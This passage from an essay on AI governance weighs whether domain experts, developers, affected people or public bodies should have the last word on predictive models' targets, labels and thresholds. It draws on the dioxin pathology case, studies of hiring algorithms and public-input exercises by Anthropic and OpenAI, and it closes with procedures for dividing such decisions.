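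Predictive models suit Jeffrey's division of labour better than most science does. He admitted that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without giving their probability, whereas a pneumonia model can give a probability for every X-ray. Each hospital can then set its own threshold. In the chest X-ray experiments, this worked at least as well as training the model to account for how serious each kind of error is.

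The form in which results are reported can still carry a judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by re-examining the form in which they have to communicate their results. Software designers also have to choose how to present results. If a hospital screen shows only "low", "medium" and "high" risk, whoever set the cutoffs has partly decided how worried a nurse should be.

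Jeffrey's division fails earlier than that, though, because a probability has to refer to a particular outcome. A hospital that bought Impact Pro could set any threshold, but it would still be ranking patients by expected cost. Similarly, Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 define sepsis differently, so a 10% chance of sepsis means something different under each, and changing the threshold can't convert one probability into the other.

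### Seven pathologists and the same slides

Labels don't fit the division for a further reason, which Douglas (2000) illustrates with rat livers in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. American regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the slides of the female rats' livers for that study, again in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and counted different numbers of tumours each time.

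The seven pathologists in 1990 had a new classification system meant to make such judgements clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted and counted agreement among at least four as a consensus.

Suppose 50 livers include 8 with clear cancers and 6 doubtful cases. A pathologist who counts the doubtful ones as healthy reports a cancer rate of 16%, and one who counts them as cancerous reports 28%. The higher figure could lead to needless costs for industry if the doubtful livers are healthy, while the lower one could put the public at risk if they are cancerous. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules.

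A model trained on either set of labels would learn the pathologist's rule. Even if it were perfectly calibrated, it could give an official a number that already reflected someone else's judgment about how to weigh public health against industry's costs. Douglas replies to Jeffrey that officials cannot weigh a risk they never hear about.

A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to record every doubtful case separately and let officials decide how to count them. This would help, and so would passing on the full spread of experts' ratings. But scientists also have to decide which data to discard as unreliable and which experimental methods to trust, and officials could not realistically review every such choice.

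Douglas allows values only a limited role. When a slide is unclear, a pathologist may consider which mistake would be worse, but she may not treat her wish to find a tumour as evidence that one is there. The same limit would suit doctors who label cases for a sepsis model. They also need to tell the hospital how they labelled the doubtful cases. If they labelled those as sepsis because missed cases are worse than false alarms, and the hospital then lowers the model's threshold for the same reason, that concern is counted twice.

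Whoever chooses the target and labels therefore makes value judgements, but that does not settle who it should be.

### Experts and the things they cannot write down

The experts' claim rests partly on tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. A nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. Developers can't collect everything she knows in two meetings, so she needs the power to reject a specification later, when she sees it producing wrong answers. She also has a professional duty to each patient and can lose her licence for neglecting it, which is rarely true of an engineer.

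But experts have interests of their own. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024), in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, point out that experts may hold back what they know if they fear that developers want to write it down and replace them. An expert with the last word could block a good model for the same reason. The best answer to this objection is probably that experts without authority can do just as much harm by keeping quiet, without anyone being able to tell.

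Narayanan and colleagues spent four years following an AI team at a large fashion company. The developers needed help from experts such as store managers and supply chain staff, but could not make reluctant ones meet them. The team got the knowledge it needed for one project but not for another. It did better where everyone knew whose job the task was, where the task was central to that job, and where people did it in much the same way.

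In a hospital, checking drug doses would probably meet all three conditions, since pharmacists do it every day by similar methods. Calming agitated patients would not, because nurses, porters and security guards all do it in their own ways, and for most of them it is a small part of the job. A rule that "the experts decide" would work for checking doses but would leave unclear who should decide about calming patients.

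Developers do not always say whom they mean by an expert. *What Makes An Expert?* reviewed 112 papers on machine learning systems that mentioned experts or expertise. Many never defined the term, and they rarely drew on knowledge from people without formal education or professional certificates, which would usually exclude someone whose expertise came from managing her own diabetes for thirty years.

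### Developers who tried to manage without experts

There are good reasons to let developers veto specifications that cannot work. A developer with a hundred hospitals as customers can notice the same error at forty of them, while the staff at each blame bad luck. Developers also know which goals a model can learn from the available data, and they have to answer for the product when it fails.

However, developers' responsibility for a product can be narrow. When researchers criticised Impact Pro, UnitedHealth replied that its cost model predicted cost well. Developers may also overestimate how much they can learn from data alone, and studies of hiring software give some idea of the consequences.

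Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years observing developers who were building a system to help a large international organisation choose job candidates (*When the Machine Meets the Expert*, 2021). The developers originally aimed to get the hiring experts "out the loop". As both groups worked with the technology, they began to question how they reached their own conclusions. The developers repeatedly took the experts' knowledge out of the system and put it back in, and the two groups ended up with a way of working that combined the technology with the experts' knowledge.

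Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman had earlier spent seven months at a consumer goods company they call MultiCo, which received more than 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee places. In *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), they report that MultiCo bought software from an outside company to make its choices less biased. Forty of its best employees played computer games designed to measure traits such as assertiveness. The software then scored each applicant by how closely their traits matched those of the forty.

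MultiCo had chosen the forty by their appraisal scores. If managers gave those scores, as they do in most companies, the labels reflected the managers' opinions from the start. All forty had also passed some earlier selection, so the software had no examples of people MultiCo had wrongly rejected.

In the pilot, assessors tended to choose extroverts, while the top performers were less extroverted than the average employee. The human resources (HR) managers concluded that assessors were not always looking for what makes people successful. The sample was small, at forty people, but the finding is a reason not to simply trust the experts.

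Then the staff began to use the scores:

- The HR team started with one fixed cut-off for everyone, to be consistent. It soon made exceptions, because a programme in Germany had plenty of strong applicants and one in Britain did not.
- A sales manager could not hire his own intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30%.
- Several managers feared that the software would select people who were all alike, so they began to judge candidates on qualities it did not measure.
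- The AI team found that recruiters had let one group of candidates through without using the scores, which spoiled its comparison of hiring before and after.

In spring 2019 the AI team presented results showing that assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the software worked, while the head of the AI team questioned the assessors' decisions. The HR manager said "it can be one or the other failing". They couldn't tell which, because MultiCo had no way of knowing how the rejected candidates would have done in the job.

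Other developers see much less need for experts' judgement. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. These developers relied on experts such as farmers and radiologists, but treated them as data collectors who should perform standard, repeatable tasks. When the data were poor, the developers blamed the experts, whom they saw as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them.

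Interviews are better evidence of developers' attitudes than of how their models turned out. But the attitude weakens the developers' claim to understand failures across many sites. If a form has no place to record what a farmer sees in her field, a developer who assumes she is lazy will send a supervisor instead of fixing the form.

Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* that such mistakes can reinforce themselves in occupations that people have long dismissed as women's work, such as social work. Developers who underrate what the workers know build tools that fail, and the failures then lead people to value the workers' expertise even less.

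Some developers do learn from experts voluntarily, as the 2021 hiring study shows. VU Amsterdam's *Collaborative AI*, which sums up four years of fieldwork, advises developers to let experts help choose what a model should focus on from the beginning. In one project, a complex algorithm for matching candidates to jobs failed because it did not fit the way recruiters worked, while a simpler tool that pointed out overlooked candidates succeeded. This evidence supports giving experts real influence over the target, but it is weaker support for giving them the last word, since neither group in the 2021 study seems to have prevailed by overruling the other.

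### The people affected

The people a model judges have a claim to the last word because they live with its mistakes. They also notice problems that others miss. Applicants told MultiCo that the games gave them no chance to show what they could do. One explained to the researchers how two friends could cheat on a memory game by photographing the figures.

One problem is that each person has a stake in their own result. An applicant who fails a test has a reason to call it unfair, and a borrower may care more about getting a loan than about whether the lender survives. Another is that the people who turn up to a consultation may be unlike those who stay at home. Organisers can reduce both problems by asking a broad group about general rules before anyone knows how the rules will affect them. Three exercises have used a similar approach.

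In 2019, a team led by Min Kyung Lee described WeBuildAI, a system for a Pittsburgh charity that collects spare food and delivers it to local organisations. Somebody has to decide whether a donation should go to the nearest organisation or to a needier one farther away. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their own views, for example by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each new donation, the models ranked the recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

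Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. The researchers found that the method improved how the food would be distributed and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions. But the study involved one small charity with a single, well-defined choice to make, and the participants already knew its work.

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project put a much broader question to about 1,000 Americans. For Collective Constitutional AI, they asked participants to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those with wide support across groups with different opinions, and used them to train a small model.

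The public's rules and Anthropic's own overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's rules did as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude models.

Ordinary people can evidently write rules that a developer can use. But the researchers dropped statements that divided the participants, so the exercise gave the least guidance on disputed questions, which most needed an authority to settle them.

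In 2025, as part of what it calls collective alignment, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should respond to requests on which people's values differ, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec. The two largely agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed the document on some points, which it chose itself.

Only WeBuildAI used participants' votes to produce the ranking directly. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the public gave advice, much as OpenAI's council of psychologists did on erotic content. A cross-section of the public can also include few of the people a rule affects most. For example, a thousand randomly chosen adults would include only a few who had ever had a psychotic episode, but a rule about how chatbots should respond to delusions matters far more to them than to the rest.

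### Public bodies

A law binds a company whether or not the company agrees with it, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who wrote it. No panel of doctors or survey of users has that legitimacy. A law can also help a company that wants to do more. Upstart feared losing investors if it used a less accurate model, but if every lender had to accept the same loss of accuracy, investors would have fewer alternatives.

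But legislators know little about any particular hospital ward or loan book, and they work slowly. Public bodies can also reverse their positions, as the CFPB did on disparate impact, or postpone their own rules, as the EU did for credit models.

Companies can rewrite their rules too, usually with less warning and no obligation to consult anyone, while a regulator has to act in public. This requirement is only a modest safeguard, since the CFPB adopted its rule unchanged despite mostly hostile comments. The more persuasive reply is that a law does not have to contain a specification. It can forbid certain outcomes, require a company to run tests and publish its reasons, and let a regulator stop a system, while leaving the labels to people who know the work.

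Even when public bodies have the last word, they depend on specialists. Maine's government had the legal right to decide how much dioxin was acceptable, but it relied on a vote by seven pathologists whom the industry had paid.

### Dividing the work, and what to do when the parts interact

None of these claims is strong enough to cover a whole specification, so one option is to give each group the last word on the part it understands best. Clinicians might define the labels and weigh missed cases against false alarms, developers might choose the loss function, patients might help choose the target, and the law might set the outer limits.

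A change to one part of a specification can alter what another part does. Suppose a chief nurse sets the threshold for a ward alert at 15% because that produces about 20 alarms a night, which her staff can handle. The doctors then widen the label "deterioration", which used to mean a transfer to intensive care, to include any urgent visit from a senior doctor. More patients now count as positive cases, so a model retrained on the new label gives higher probabilities, and the same threshold produces 45 alarms a night. The doctors changed only their own part of the specification, but the nurse's threshold no longer has the effect she wanted.

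MultiCo's cut-off had a similar weakness. The AI team calculated it from a pilot, and it stopped making sense when the number of applicants differed between programmes. Four procedures could help with problems like these.

The parties can write down their reasons. If the chief nurse records that she chose 15% in order to get about 20 alarms a night, the developers know they must tell her when the number of alarms changes. Rudner similarly thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and that making them unconsciously leaves part of the method "scientifically out of control". People can invent respectable reasons afterwards, so the record is worth more if they write it before they see any results.

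They can also agree on tests in advance and repeat all of them whenever anyone changes any part. For the ward alert, the tests might measure the number of alarms a night, the share of deteriorating patients it catches, and the results for patients with poor access to care. MultiCo could have agreed to hire a few applicants whom the software and the assessors rated differently, and to compare their work after a year. This would have taken time and used up some places, but it would have given the HR manager and the AI team better evidence to discuss.

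The tests will not settle some disputes. Upstart and its monitor, for example, could not agree on which test to use. The parties therefore need to name a tie-breaker at the start. At Facebook this was Mark Zuckerberg, but he judged proposals partly by the metric that his staff were questioning. A person or committee with no stake in the disputed measure would be better, though it may be hard to find one who also understands the subject.

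Critics could fairly say that whoever breaks ties has the last word on everything, so the division is only for show. The risk is smaller if the tie-breaker can rule only on disputes that the agreed tests did not settle, must choose between the options the parties proposed, and must publish reasons.

The last procedure gives someone the right to halt a system's use. Duke's team discussed switching off Sepsis Watch if it missed its targets, whereas OpenAI's council could only object. A person who can stop a system does not need to win every argument about how to build it, so this right suits the staff and patients who see the damage first. But switching off an alert can also hurt patients if it was catching cases the staff would have missed. A hospital could let the chief nurse suspend the alert immediately on her own authority, and require a committee to decide within a week whether to turn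 it back on.
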